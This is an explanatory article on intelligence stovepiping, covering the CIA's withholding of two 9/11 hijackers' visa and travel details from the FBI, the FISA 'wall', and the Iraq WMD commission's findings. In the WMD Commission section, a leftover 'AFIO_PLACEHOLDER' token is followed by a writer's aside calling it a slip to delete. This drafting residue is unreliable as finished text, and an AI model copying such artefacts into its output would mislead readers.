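# Intelligence stovepiping from the 9/11 attacks to the Iraq WMD assessments

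## What stovepiping means and how US intelligence was divided

In intelligence work, stovepiping means that information moves up and down inside one organisation without reaching others who need it. A stovepipe carries smoke from the stove to the roof and lets none into the rest of the house. Several US agencies held true warnings before al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, but nobody put them together. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the agencies did combine their reports but reached a wrong conclusion about Iraq's weapons, partly because only some of the people involved knew how weak the reports were.

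Terrorist watchlists are one example. On the day of the attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had 12 terrorist suspects on its list of people that carriers must not fly. The State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists, called TIPOFF, had some 60,000. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* reports that the longtime head of the FAA's civil aviation security division testified that he had not known TIPOFF existed until he heard it mentioned at a public hearing in January 2004, more than two years after the attacks. According to the Commission, the FAA could see part of the TIPOFF list but seems to have thought the data too hard to work with.

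Stovepiping also means passing raw reports to leaders without having analysts check them first. Information then reaches leaders too easily, whereas in the FAA's case it was hardly shared at all. For example, a defence official might give the president's staff a defector's story without asking the analysts, who know that the defector has lied before. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reported that Senator Jay Rockefeller made an accusation of this kind in April 2005 about a senior Pentagon official and Iraqi exiles.

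### The two inquiries

Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, or 9/11 Commission, in November 2002. Its ten members, five from each party, had to give a full account of how the attacks happened and recommend ways to prevent others. Its mandate covered intelligence, law enforcement, immigration, diplomacy and aviation security, so it could trace information from one department to the next and see where it stopped. The Commission could issue subpoenas, and by the time it published its report in July 2004, it had reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people.

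President George W. Bush set up the other inquiry himself, by an executive order of 6 February 2004. Its full name was the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction. People call it the WMD Commission or, after its chairmen, the Robb-Silberman Commission: Charles Robb was a former senator and Laurence Silberman a federal appeals judge. As the WMD Commission's *About the Commission* records, its members delivered their report on 31 March 2005 after a year of study and hundreds of interviews. Some people doubted that a panel of the president's own making would be independent, or would get what it asked for without the power of subpoena. AFIO_PLACEHOLDER

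(The bracketed placeholder just above is my slip and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.)

According to the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO, 2014), Silberman addressed that worry by promising his colleagues that he would resign if the government refused any request for information, and he later had to invoke the promise. *Case Study*, the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, says that the members eventually saw every document the agencies had used, including raw messages from officers in the field and the articles on Iraq's weapons written for the president.

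The WMD Commission's *Overview of the Report* states that the members had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments they received. They interviewed policymakers only to learn what the agencies had told them. Rockefeller's accusation therefore fell outside the commission's work, and the Senate intelligence committee looked into it separately.

### Who did what in 2001

More than a dozen agencies and parts of agencies did intelligence work for the US government in 2001. The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), George Tenet, ran one of them, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and nominally led them all. But about 80 per cent of intelligence spending went to agencies inside the Defense Department, and the DCI could not move their money or dismiss their heads. The 9/11 Commission judged that his real authority depended on how close he was to the president.

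The CIA itself had two sides with different habits. Officers in the Directorate of Operations recruited and ran spies from stations abroad and saw headquarters as a support service for the field. Analysts in the Directorate of Intelligence judged one another by their publications, much as academics do, although theirs were secret. An analyst of Iraqi chemistry could spend years working with reports from an Iraqi chemist without learning who he was. A Counterterrorist Center, dating from the mid-1980s, brought the two sides together with people from other agencies, but most of its chiefs came from operations and its main work was supporting operations. In 1994 the CIA's inspector general criticised the center's capacity to warn of attacks.

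The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepted foreign communications and broke codes. The law barred it from deliberately collecting the communications of US citizens, or of anyone inside the United States, without a warrant. It did not seek warrants for communications between people in the United States and people abroad, because its officials believed this was the FBI's job and did not want to look as if they were targeting people at home.

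The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) worked inside the country, mostly on crimes. Its 56 field offices set their own priorities, and managers measured performance by arrests, indictments and convictions, which long intelligence investigations might never produce. The FBI named one "office of origin" for each large investigation. New York had that role for every case about Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, so most of what the FBI knew about al-Qaeda was held there. Other offices were reluctant to work on cases for which they would get no credit. The FBI also had no reports officers, who at the CIA turned field notes into reports others could read. Its analysts could often get a file only if they knew someone on the squad that had it.

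Three organisations with smaller roles matter mainly in the Iraq case. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studied foreign armed forces and had some human sources of its own. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) analysed intelligence collected by other agencies. The Energy Department could draw on the national laboratories' expertise in nuclear weapons.

This arrangement had suited the Cold War. Agencies could count Soviet tanks and missiles year after year, and each could specialise, gather its own material and send the others formal, finished reports. Each department also had its own duties and wanted intelligence to support them. The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* describes the departments as stoves "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own".

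### From the source to the president

In an invented example, a CIA officer in a foreign capital meets an engineer who says that his brother-in-law has seen a factory making nerve gas. That night the officer writes an operational cable, an internal CIA message about running a source. The cable records who the engineer is, what the CIA pays him, that the story is second-hand, that he has twice asked for an American visa, and that the officer does not quite trust him. It goes to the Directorate of Operations and normally no further.

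If headquarters approves, a reports officer turns the cable into a report for readers at other agencies. The report includes the factory but identifies the engineer only by a phrase such as "a source with indirect access", and it leaves out the money, the visa and the brother-in-law.

There are good reasons for these cuts. If only six people have been inside the factory, a mention of somebody's brother-in-law may be enough for the local security police to identify the source. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer exposed in the 1990s, had sold the Soviet Union the names of people spying for the United States, and a number of them died. Technical systems need the same caution. The WMD Commission's *Information Sharing* warns that even an accidental disclosure can make useless a system that cost billions of dollars and took more than a decade to acquire.

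The disseminated report is still what the WMD Commission's *An Intelligence Community Primer* calls raw intelligence. An analyst then compares it with intercepts, satellite images and newspapers, and considers whether it fits and whether somebody planted it. The analyst's written assessment is finished intelligence. It might state that the country is probably producing nerve gas, citing "several sources". Leaders have no time to sift hundreds of reports, so this condensing is necessary too. But a reader can no longer tell how much of the judgement depends on the engineer, or whether another agency's report traces back to the same brother-in-law.

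The analysis may then go into the President's Daily Brief (PDB), a set of short articles given to the president each morning. CIA analysts particularly wanted their work to appear there. The WMD Commission found that the articles were so short that they left little room to express doubt, and that the headlines left none. A series of articles on one subject also looked like growing confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

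The slower route produces a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' formal joint judgement. The National Intelligence Council, which is responsible for these estimates, first sets the exact question. One of its officers oversees a draft, the agencies send senior representatives to argue over it, and an agency that still disagrees can write a dissent. Outside readers review the text before a board under the DCI approves it. The process normally takes several months. For the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the agencies had three weeks, and one long meeting replaced the usual rounds of argument, although the WMD Commission concluded that the haste did not substantially affect the judgements.

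When specialists meet to review an intelligence estimate, they can restore details that were cut at earlier stages. At the 2002 meeting on Iraq, however, they did not know how heavily the judgements on biological weapons relied on a single source, or that intelligence officers had already identified another source as a fabricator. More detail was lost at the end of the process, when the National Intelligence Council's staff tried to make the secret estimate match a public paper they had been preparing on Iraq. They dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments, the summary on which busy readers rely.

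### Need-to-know, originator control and FISA warrants

A security clearance did not by itself entitle an official to read a secret. Under the need-to-know rule, the holder of the secret first had to be satisfied that the official's work required it. The rule limited the damage one traitor could do, a danger the CIA knew well after Aldrich Ames was caught spying for Moscow. The 9/11 Commission argued that its weakness was that the holder had to know in advance who would need the information. That was hard for an officer who had only part of the relevant intelligence and did not know who had the rest.

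The originating agency could also keep control of information after sharing it. Recipients could not pass on a report marked ORCON, for "originator controlled", without that agency's consent. The NSA similarly required recipients of its reports about bin Laden to get approval before sharing the contents with criminal investigators or prosecutors. The WMD Commission objected that collectors had come to treat information as their property when it belonged to the government as a whole. It also noted that the incentives favored withholding information, because officials were held accountable for security breaches but not for failures to share.

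The 9/11 Commission recommended separating the content of a report from the details of its source, so that more people could read the content and ask for the source details if they needed them. This would clearly help an officer trying to find a suspect. It would help much less with the engineer's story about nerve gas, because the reader has to decide whether to believe the story, and the withheld details are the ones that would settle that.

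Until 1978 the attorney general could authorise surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States without asking a court. That year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) began requiring approval from a special court, which sits in secret, and Congress later extended the requirement to physical searches. An ordinary criminal search warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For a FISA warrant, the government had to show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or the agent of one, so suspicious behaviour without that connection was not enough. The act counts an international terrorist group as a foreign power.

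The FBI could not take its request to the court directly. The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review examined every application and presented it to the judges. Courts had also read FISA to require that gathering foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of the search, so that prosecutors could not use the act to get around the stricter rules for criminal warrants. That requirement, and officials' exaggerated ideas of what it forbade, led to the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators that became known as the wall.

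## The two hijackers the CIA knew and the FBI was not told about

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two Saudi members of al-Qaeda, were among the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 on 11 September 2001 and crashed it into the Pentagon. CIA officers had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar held a US visa, and since March 2000 that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI learned both facts only in late August 2001. According to the staff of the joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees, only one of the other seventeen hijackers, Hazmi's younger brother Salem, had come to the notice of US intelligence before the attacks.

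Several later inquiries reviewed the case. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* covers the missed chances of 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) starts earlier and reconstructs what the FBI did and did not receive. Both use invented first names for most of the officers, which do not always match. The Justice Department's "Donna" and "Peter" appear to be the Commission's "Jane" and "Dave".

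On 12 October 2000, two al-Qaeda suicide bombers in a boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden, Yemen, and killed 17 sailors. The FBI's New York office led the investigation, and its agents badly wanted to find a man known as Khallad, who they believed was the mastermind.

| Date | Fact | Who held it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Mihdhar, on his way to meet suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur, has a US visa | The CIA's Bin Laden unit, including FBI staff on loan to it | FBI headquarters, the FBI's New York office, the State Department's watchlist staff |
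| March 2000 | Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on 15 January | CIA stations abroad and the Bin Laden unit | The FBI and the watchlist staff |
| January 2001 | A source picks out Khallad in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur (wrongly, as it turned out) | The CIA | The FBI's Cole investigators |
| 15 May 2001 | "John", a CIA official on loan to the FBI, rereads the cables on the visa and the flight | "John" and a CIA colleague | "John's" FBI counterparts |
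| 11 June 2001 | Cole investigators in New York see photographs from Kuala Lumpur | "Dave" of the CIA knows of the visa, the flight and Khallad; "Jane" of the FBI has read NSA reports on Mihdhar | The Cole investigators |
| 21 August 2001 | "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, finds the cable on Hazmi's flight | "Mary", then "Jane" | The Cole investigators and senior managers at both agencies |
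| 24 August 2001 | Both men go on the TIPOFF watchlist | The State Department and border officials | The New York office, which still has no written request to search |
| 28 August 2001 | "Jane" sends New York a lead marked "Routine" | One intelligence agent, who gets the search | The Cole investigators can read the lead but may not act on it |

### Kuala Lumpur and the unsent notice

Late in 1999 the NSA was analysing communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The communications indicated that an "operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, early in January, and gave three first names: Nawaf, Khalid and Salem. The NSA reported this to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center and to the FBI. It later told the Justice Department's OIG that its database had held information at the time identifying Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, a friend of Khalid, but nobody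 had asked it to research the names.

The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar, and by 5 January it had a photocopy of his passport, which contained a valid multiple-entry US visa. Mihdhar had listed New York as his destination on the visa application.

"Dwight", an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit, saw the cables about the visa within hours. At about 9.30 that morning he began drafting a formal notice to FBI headquarters and the New York office, with Mihdhar's passport details, visa and New York destination. Only the unit's supervisors could release it. At about four in the afternoon "Michelle", the CIA desk officer following Mihdhar, added a line asking colleagues to "pls hold off" for now, on the authority of the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later she told several CIA stations in a long cable that Mihdhar's travel documents, including the visa, had gone to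 the FBI "for further investigation".

Nobody has found evidence that the CIA gave the documents to the FBI. "Michelle" could not remember who had told her that it had, and the FBI had no record of receiving them. Her cable was internal, so nobody at FBI headquarters saw it or could object to it. A CIA officer who read it would have assumed that the FBI already knew.

About a week later, "Dwight" emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the notice was "a no go" or whether he should rewrite it. The CIA could find no reply. In mid-February, he asked a contractor to clear some old drafts out of the computer system but to keep this one.

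The FBI did receive some of the information. "James", a CIA officer working in the FBI's operations centre, told two FBI supervisors that Mihdhar had travelled to Malaysia and met other suspected al-Qaeda members there. He then emailed CIA colleagues a record of exactly what he had told the supervisors, in case the FBI later complained that it had not been informed. The email does not mention the visa, although he had read about it in three cables and in the draft notice. The Justice Department's OIG concluded from this that he had not told the FBI about the visa. The FBI made poor use of the information it did receive. It included the Malaysian trip in a daily threat update for its director but never entered it in a searchable system.

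### From Bangkok to San Diego

In Malaysia, surveillance teams photographed Mihdhar meeting several unidentified men. On 8 January he left for Bangkok with two of them. CIA officers asked for help identifying the travellers there and arranged an airport alert in case Mihdhar tried to leave Thailand, but they lost him.

Early in March, Bangkok replied that one of the companions was Nawaf al Hazmi and that he had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Mihdhar had been on the same plane, but nobody in US intelligence discovered this until August 2001. One CIA office replied that it had read the message "with interest". No one put Hazmi on a watchlist or told the FBI. Unlike FBI agents, the CIA's desk officers did not keep a case from beginning to end, and by March the officer who had been watching the travellers to Malaysia had moved on to other work.

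By then the two men were living in San Diego under their own names. They had California driving licences, bank accounts and a used car. They took flying lessons, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. On 20 March someone in their apartment called the facility in the Middle East whose communications had first led the NSA to them. Investigators found the call in the telephone company's records only after the attacks.

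In May, Hazmi and Mihdhar moved into the house of a man who had been an FBI informant since 1994. He told his FBI handler that two Saudi visitors were staying with him. The handler said he got only their first names, Nawaf and Khalid, and did not pursue the matter because the informant described them as good Muslims who had come to visit and study. The informant's own accounts vary, and in one he said he had not mentioned the boarders at all. The handler had never heard of the Malaysian meeting and saw no reason for concern about two Saudi students. It is unclear whether the names would have meant more to him if the CIA had sent its notice in January, since it would have gone to headquarters and New York, not San Diego. Mihdhar left the United States on 10 June 2000, while Hazmi stayed.

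### Khallad in the photographs

After the Cole bombing, the CIA and FBI jointly ran a source who knew a good deal about bin Laden's men. The FBI officer who met him, "Max", shared no language with him, so a CIA officer did the talking and translated only when something seemed to matter to the FBI. On 16 December 2000 the source recognised Khallad in a photograph supplied by the Yemeni authorities, and the CIA officer had him repeat the identification for "Max".

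CIA officers had begun to wonder whether Khallad and Khalid al Mihdhar were the same person. At the next debriefing, early in January 2001, the CIA officer showed the source two photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The source did not recognise Mihdhar, but he was 90 per cent sure that the other man was Khallad. If he was right, the man the FBI most wanted for the Cole bombing had been at the same meeting as Mihdhar.

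This time the officer apparently did not repeat the identification for "Max". The CIA recorded it in an internal cable. The report for other agencies on the same debriefing was detailed but omitted the photographs. "Max" relied on such reports to learn what the source had told the CIA, and the 34-page summary of the source's information that he sent to FBI headquarters did not mention Kuala Lumpur. On 1 February, agents from New York flew out to question the source about Khallad. The CIA officer who had shown the source the photographs was in the room, but the agents still did not learn that the photographs existed.

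The source was mistaken. The man in the picture was Hazmi, according to the Justice Department's OIG. But Khallad had travelled with Hazmi and Mihdhar, flying with them from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok under another name. The misidentification therefore led the CIA to link Khallad correctly to the two men, but the agency still did not resume its search for Mihdhar.

Cofer Black, who headed the Counterterrorist Center until May 2002, told Congress in September 2002 that the FBI had had access to the identification from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission and the Justice Department's inspector general both reviewed the documents and concluded that the FBI had not. The failure looks more like bad procedure than concealment, since the CIA officer and "Max" were on good terms and the officer may not have realised what the identification meant.

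In May 2001 the CIA official "John" began looking again at the January 2000 meeting in Kuala Lumpur. He had been deputy chief of the Bin Laden unit at the time of the meeting and now worked at FBI headquarters. Many threat reports were arriving that spring, and he wondered whether the meeting might show where an attack would come. On 15 May he and a CIA colleague reread the old cables, including those about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles. He wrote to "Dave", a CIA analyst who had studied the Cole attack, that "something bad was definitely up". But he was focused on South-East Asia, and he did not try to find out whether any of the men were in the United States or raise the possibility with his FBI colleagues.

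### The wall's rules in 2001

"John's" questions led to a meeting with the Cole investigators in New York, where one visitor thought the wall barred her from speaking.

By 2001 the Justice Department and the FISA court required the FBI to keep intelligence investigations separate from criminal ones. If the FBI tapped a telephone under a FISA warrant and overheard a man discussing explosives, intelligence agents could read the transcript, but agents building a criminal case had to wait until someone outside that case had screened the material and passed it "over the wall". In al-Qaeda investigations, the FISA court did the screening itself.

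The rules had recently become stricter. After the FISA court learned of many errors in applications it had approved, the FBI allowed only intelligence agents to see what came from FISA searches and wiretaps. The restriction also covered any CIA or NSA report derived from them. Everyone at the FBI who read the material had to acknowledge in writing that criminal investigators could have it only with the court's approval. The CIA and NSA did not have to sign, but they had to mark these reports. The NSA replied that sorting its reports as they went out would delay them, so it marked all the counterterrorism intelligence it gave the FBI. As a result, a report could be restricted even if none of its contents came from a FISA warrant.

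An FBI officer who wanted to share such a report with a criminal investigator could ask the NSA, which said it took between one and five business days on average to answer. The NSA's reports about Mihdhar predated this procedure and carried an older warning, which required permission from the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review.

### New York, 11 June 2001

"Jane", "Dave" and "Mary" visited the Cole investigators that day. Between them they knew, or could easily have found out, nearly everything the investigators needed.

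"Jane" was an analyst at FBI headquarters who supported the Cole investigation. "John" had given her three of the surveillance photographs and told her that one of the men was called Khalid al Mihdhar. She did not know why they had been taken, and nobody had told her that Khallad had been identified. She had searched Intelink, the database that agencies used for sharing reports, and found the NSA's original reports on the Malaysian meeting, but nothing about the visa or the flight, because the CIA had kept that information in internal cables. The NSA reports carried the warning about criminal investigators, and most of the people she was speaking to were criminal investigators, so she did not mention the reports.

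The rule kept her from telling the agents that NSA reports tied Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The agents had helped discover that facility while investigating the 1998 embassy bombings, and the 9/11 Commission judged that the link would have made them very interested in Mihdhar.

"Dave" knew far more, including that Mihdhar had a US visa and had named New York as his destination, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and that a source had placed Khallad with Mihdhar. He volunteered none of this, and nobody asked him directly. He later told investigators that CIA analysts were not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. "Jane" had assumed that he would speak up if he had the answers.

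"Mary", the FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Laden unit, had access to the CIA's internal cables but had not yet looked into the matter. She had opened one of the January 2000 cables soon after it was sent. In it, "Michelle" wrote that the FBI already had Mihdhar's travel documents. "Mary" later told the Justice Department's inspector general that she did not remember knowing about the visa.

The Cole investigators had questioned Fahd al Quso, a suspect in Yemeni custody, who admitted carrying money to Khallad in Bangkok in January 2000 and claimed he had originally meant to meet him in Malaysia. "Dave" had suggested showing the New York agents the photographs in case Quso was in them, and "Jane" asked the agents whether they could see Quso. The agents asked why someone had taken the pictures and followed the men, and where the other pictures were. The meeting ended without an answer from "Jane",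 who could not give one, or from "Dave".

The wall, which people often blame for what happened at that meeting, explains "Jane's" silence but hardly explains "Dave's". A visa in a photocopied passport and an airline journey were the facts that would have started a search inside the United States, and neither came from a FISA wiretap. The FBI did not learn of them because the CIA controlled its own internal cables and "Dave" believed he could not speak for his agency.

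Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa. On 4 July he flew to New York.

### The search in August

"John" had asked "Mary" to go through all the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She began on 24 July and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and understood at once what it meant. The next day, the immigration service told her and "Jane" that Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July and that it had no record of Hazmi ever leaving. "Mary" and "Jane" assumed that Hazmi had left with Mihdhar in June 2000, but he was still in the country.

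"Mary" had the CIA request the watchlisting, and both names were on TIPOFF by 24 August. "Jane" took on the search inside the United States. She telephoned an agent in New York, but her written request, known in the FBI as a lead, did not go out until 28 August. She wrote that she wanted the search to begin as soon as possible but marked the lead "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days.

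One of the Cole agents read the lead on Mihdhar and wanted to join the search. "Jane" told him that he could not because he was a criminal agent. She also thought he had to destroy his copy of the lead because it contained NSA information. He asked her to check with the FBI's national security lawyers, and she reported that only intelligence agents could search for Mihdhar or attend an interview with him. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". "Jane" replied that she had not made the rules.

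The FBI analyst had misread the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators, and so, apparently, had everyone else involved. The 9/11 Commission found that the Cole agent could have joined the search for Mihdhar straight away. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the Cole bombing, so the agent could have searched for him under the existing criminal case. The NSA had by then agreed to let the agent have its information. The actual rules were restrictive, but people believed they were stricter still, and that belief kept out the agents who knew al-Qaeda best and had long experience of finding suspects.

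The FBI instead assigned the search to a single intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York's criminal and driving-licence records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a lead to Los Angeles, because Mihdhar had first arrived there. As far as the Commission could tell, nobody above a deputy section chief at FBI headquarters had discussed the search in any depth.

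### What the inspectors general found

The Justice Department's inspector general had full authority to examine only the FBI's side. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, the relevant chapter of that review, draws on more than 70 interviews, but the investigators depended on the CIA for access to its files and staff. This hindered the investigators, who learned of "Dwight's" draft notice only in February 2004, when they spotted its title in a list of CIA documents that FBI staff had opened. The CIA's inspector general had not found it either. The investigators had to interview several people again, and everyone connected with the notice said they remembered nothing about it.

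The FBI was also at fault, because it put employees where they could see the CIA's information but never settled what they should do when they saw something important. Five FBI employees worked in the Bin Laden unit at some point in 2000 and 2001, all with access to the CIA's internal cables. Each of the four who were there in January 2000 had opened a cable or draft that mentioned the visa. None could pass on CIA information without permission, even by telephone, but their instructions were vague. "Malcolm", on loan from New York, saw himself as his office's "eyes and ears" and chose which cables to read mostly by their subject lines. One supervisor tried to read everything and could not keep up, while his successor did not think reading the cables was his job.

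The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. They included managers and junior staff, in the field and at headquarters, and some were on loan from the FBI and NSA. As recently as December 1999, the Counterterrorist Center had reminded every CIA field office of its duty to report suspected terrorists for the watchlist. The inspector general concluded that there was no working watchlist programme and attributed the lapse to overwork, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement.

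Having so many readers may have made matters worse, because when fifty people have seen a cable, each can reasonably assume that someone closer to the case has dealt with it. This is an inference, but it fits the reply from the office that had read about Hazmi's flight "with interest" and did nothing more.

Congress's Joint Inquiry had attributed such failures partly to the agencies' different missions, legal powers and habits, and had argued that the CIA was reluctant to share information because it wanted to protect its sources. The CIA Office of Inspector General broadly agreed in the case of the two hijackers. It found no lawbreaking or misconduct, but recommended that an outside board judge whether particular managers, including Tenet, had failed in their duties. The Washington Times (2007) reported that CIA director Porter Goss and his successor, Michael Hayden, refused to set up the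 board.

Those criticized by the inspector general objected to the report. In *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report*, Tenet (2005) noted that he was being allowed to read the full draft for the first time. *Joint Response to OIG Report* stated that nearly every charge that could be researched had serious problems, and that the inspector general had used the CIA's emails and cables selectively. This reply was initially due in ten days, though the inspector general's report had taken years to prepare, and it was finished well after that deadline.

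### Whether the CIA withheld the visa on purpose

Some people have alleged that the CIA withheld the information deliberately, not through mismanagement. Mark Rossini, an FBI agent who had worked in the Bin Laden unit, said publicly in 2009 that a CIA officer there had told him the matter was not the FBI's business. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator in 2001, suggested in an interview released in 2011 that CIA officers had kept quiet because they hoped to recruit the two men as sources. He was inferring this and had no document to prove it. Tenet, Black and a third former CIA officer rejected it in a joint statement. In a 2021 court declaration, an investigator for one of the defendants in the 9/11 case at Guantánamo Bay reported that former officials, many of them unnamed, had repeated versions of the theory.

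The best evidence of a deliberate act is "Michelle's" line on the draft notice, which shows that somebody decided to stop the message, at least temporarily. The CIA Office of Inspector General thought the draft had apparently been in the wrong format or needed editing, but the Justice Department's OIG said it could not determine why the notice never went out. The format explanation is harder to believe because nobody answered "Dwight" when he offered to rewrite the draft. "James's" careful email, which included everything but the visa, is also hard to explain as an accident, and he declined to speak to the Justice Department's investigators.

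Other evidence makes a plan to hide Mihdhar's visa from the FBI less likely. The Bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 such notices between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI, so it was not refusing to deal with the FBI in general. Someone trying to hide the visa would also have been unlikely to leave it in cables that four FBI employees could open. All four told the Justice Department's inspector general that they did not recall anyone at the CIA drawing their attention to the visa, which is hard to reconcile with Rossini's later account. The deputy chief whose authority "Michelle" cited was "John", who reopened the case in 2001 and assigned "Mary" to work on the cables. He told investigators that he remembered nothing about the notice, and the CIA's computer records do not show that he ever opened it.

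The decision to hold one message on 5 January 2000 is therefore well documented, but a decision to hide two terrorists from the FBI for the next nineteen months is not. Neglect also explains better than deliberate concealment why nobody in the CIA seems to have used the cable on Hazmi's flight for anything, including recruitment. The reason for the original hold is still unknown.

### What finding them might have changed

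Putting the names on TIPOFF would probably not have been enough by itself. Officials checked the list when someone applied for a visa or crossed the border, and by 24 August 2001 both men were already in the United States. Airlines used the FAA's own, far shorter list, so TIPOFF did not keep the men off an aeroplane. The CIA Office of Inspector General pointed out that an earlier listing might have stopped Mihdhar from returning in July 2001. But Hazmi was in the country throughout, and refusing Mihdhar entry would not have revealed what the others were planning.

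The 9/11 Commission thought that investigators might have found the two men with more people and a different approach, since both had used their real names, but that a search begun as late as 23 August would have needed luck as well as skill. Many FBI witnesses told the Commission that finding them would have made no difference, because agents could only have followed them onto the planes. The Commission disagreed. The government could have held both for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case, and questions about their money and travel might have led to other hijackers. The Commission judged that their detention alone "could have derailed the plan". Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, had worried that Mihdhar's departure from the United States in 2000 could endanger the operation, because he would have to get back in.

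## The Phoenix memo, Moussaoui and the threat reports of summer 2001

In the summer of 2001, while "Mary" reread the old cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, US intelligence agencies were receiving threat reports in numbers that most of their officials thought unprecedented. The reports alarmed the president's advisers but rarely gave a target, a date or a method. FBI agents and CIA officers at lower levels had much more specific leads. Besides the information about the two hijackers, they had a memo from the FBI's Phoenix office about aviation students, the arrest in Minnesota of a French flight student named Zacarias Moussaoui, and a series of CIA reports about a man nicknamed Mukhtar. Nobody connected these leads with one another or with the general warnings, even when they arrived in the same week.

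| Date in 2001 | Among senior officials | At working level |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 July | Domestic agencies hear a CIA threat briefing that they believe they may not pass on | An FBI agent in Phoenix writes a memo about aviation students |
| 27 July | Richard Clarke tells national security adviser Condoleezza Rice that the surge of reports about an imminent attack has stopped | The Phoenix office enters the memo in the FBI's computer system |
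| 6–7 August | President Bush receives a brief on bin Laden's wish to attack inside the United States | An analyst at FBI headquarters closes the request for action on the Phoenix memo |
| 22–23 August | CIA director George Tenet hears about Moussaoui | An FBI analyst on the Moussaoui case prints the Phoenix memo and passes it to nobody |
| 28 August | No meeting on a possible attack at home has followed the 6 August brief | The CIA's Bin Laden unit learns who Mukhtar is |
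| 4 September | Clarke asks Rice whether the government is serious about al-Qaeda | The FBI sends other agencies a summary of the Moussaoui case without the agent's suspicion of a hijacking |

### The warnings of June and July

On 22 June the CIA told all its station chiefs about a possible suicide attack on an American target within days. Clarke wrote to Rice on 28 June that signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo". One report on al-Qaeda warned of something "very, very, very, very" big. The government reacted quickly abroad. The military put troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the US embassy in Yemen closed, and operations against al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries.

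Some officials suspected that the threat reports were a deception. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, questioned them, and one possibility was that bin Laden wanted to study how the United States reacted. Tenet replied that the reporting was convincing. In hindsight he seems to have been right, but the 9/11 Commission could not establish that these dramatic reports were connected to the 11 September attacks.

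On 5 July, the day after Mihdhar landed in New York, Clarke had the CIA brief the immigration service, the FAA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and Customs. Attendees told the Commission that the briefers had instructed them not to spread the information, which they took to mean that they could tell their superiors but not send warnings to their field offices. A White House official instead remembered an invitation to "do what you can" within the secrecy rules. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could send to the field but never received one. A summary might not have helped airport inspectors much, because the briefing was mostly about threats overseas.

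The FBI's own messages had the same emphasis. On 2 July it told federal and local agencies that it had no information about a credible threat inside the United States, although it could not rule one out. On 19 July the acting director, Thomas Pickard, told the heads of the field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for a plot. Rice believed that the FBI had ordered all 56 offices to watch suspected terrorists more closely, but the FBI could find only a message of 13 April, which asked the offices for information on Sunni extremists and mentioned no danger at home. The Commission's staff questioned agents around the country and found little sign that the alarm had reached anyone outside New York.

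### The brief of 6 August

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA responded with an article in the President's Daily Brief of 6 August titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack on US soil. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to tell the president that the danger was current and serious.

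Most of the evidence in the President's Daily Brief of August 6, 2001, was old. The analysts cited bin Laden's television interviews of 1997 and 1998, a 1999 plot against Los Angeles airport, and a 1998 report, which they could not corroborate, that he wanted to hijack an aircraft to free prisoners. The newer items were surveillance of federal buildings in New York, a May phone call to the US embassy in the United Arab Emirates about a group planning attacks with explosives, and about 70 FBI investigations that the bureau considered related to bin Laden.

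The published text of the one article the president received on the domestic threat omits the most recent domestic evidence that the two agencies had. It mentions neither the Phoenix memo, which had been in the FBI's computer system for ten days, nor Mihdhar's visa, which "Mary" had found in the CIA's cables on 24 July.

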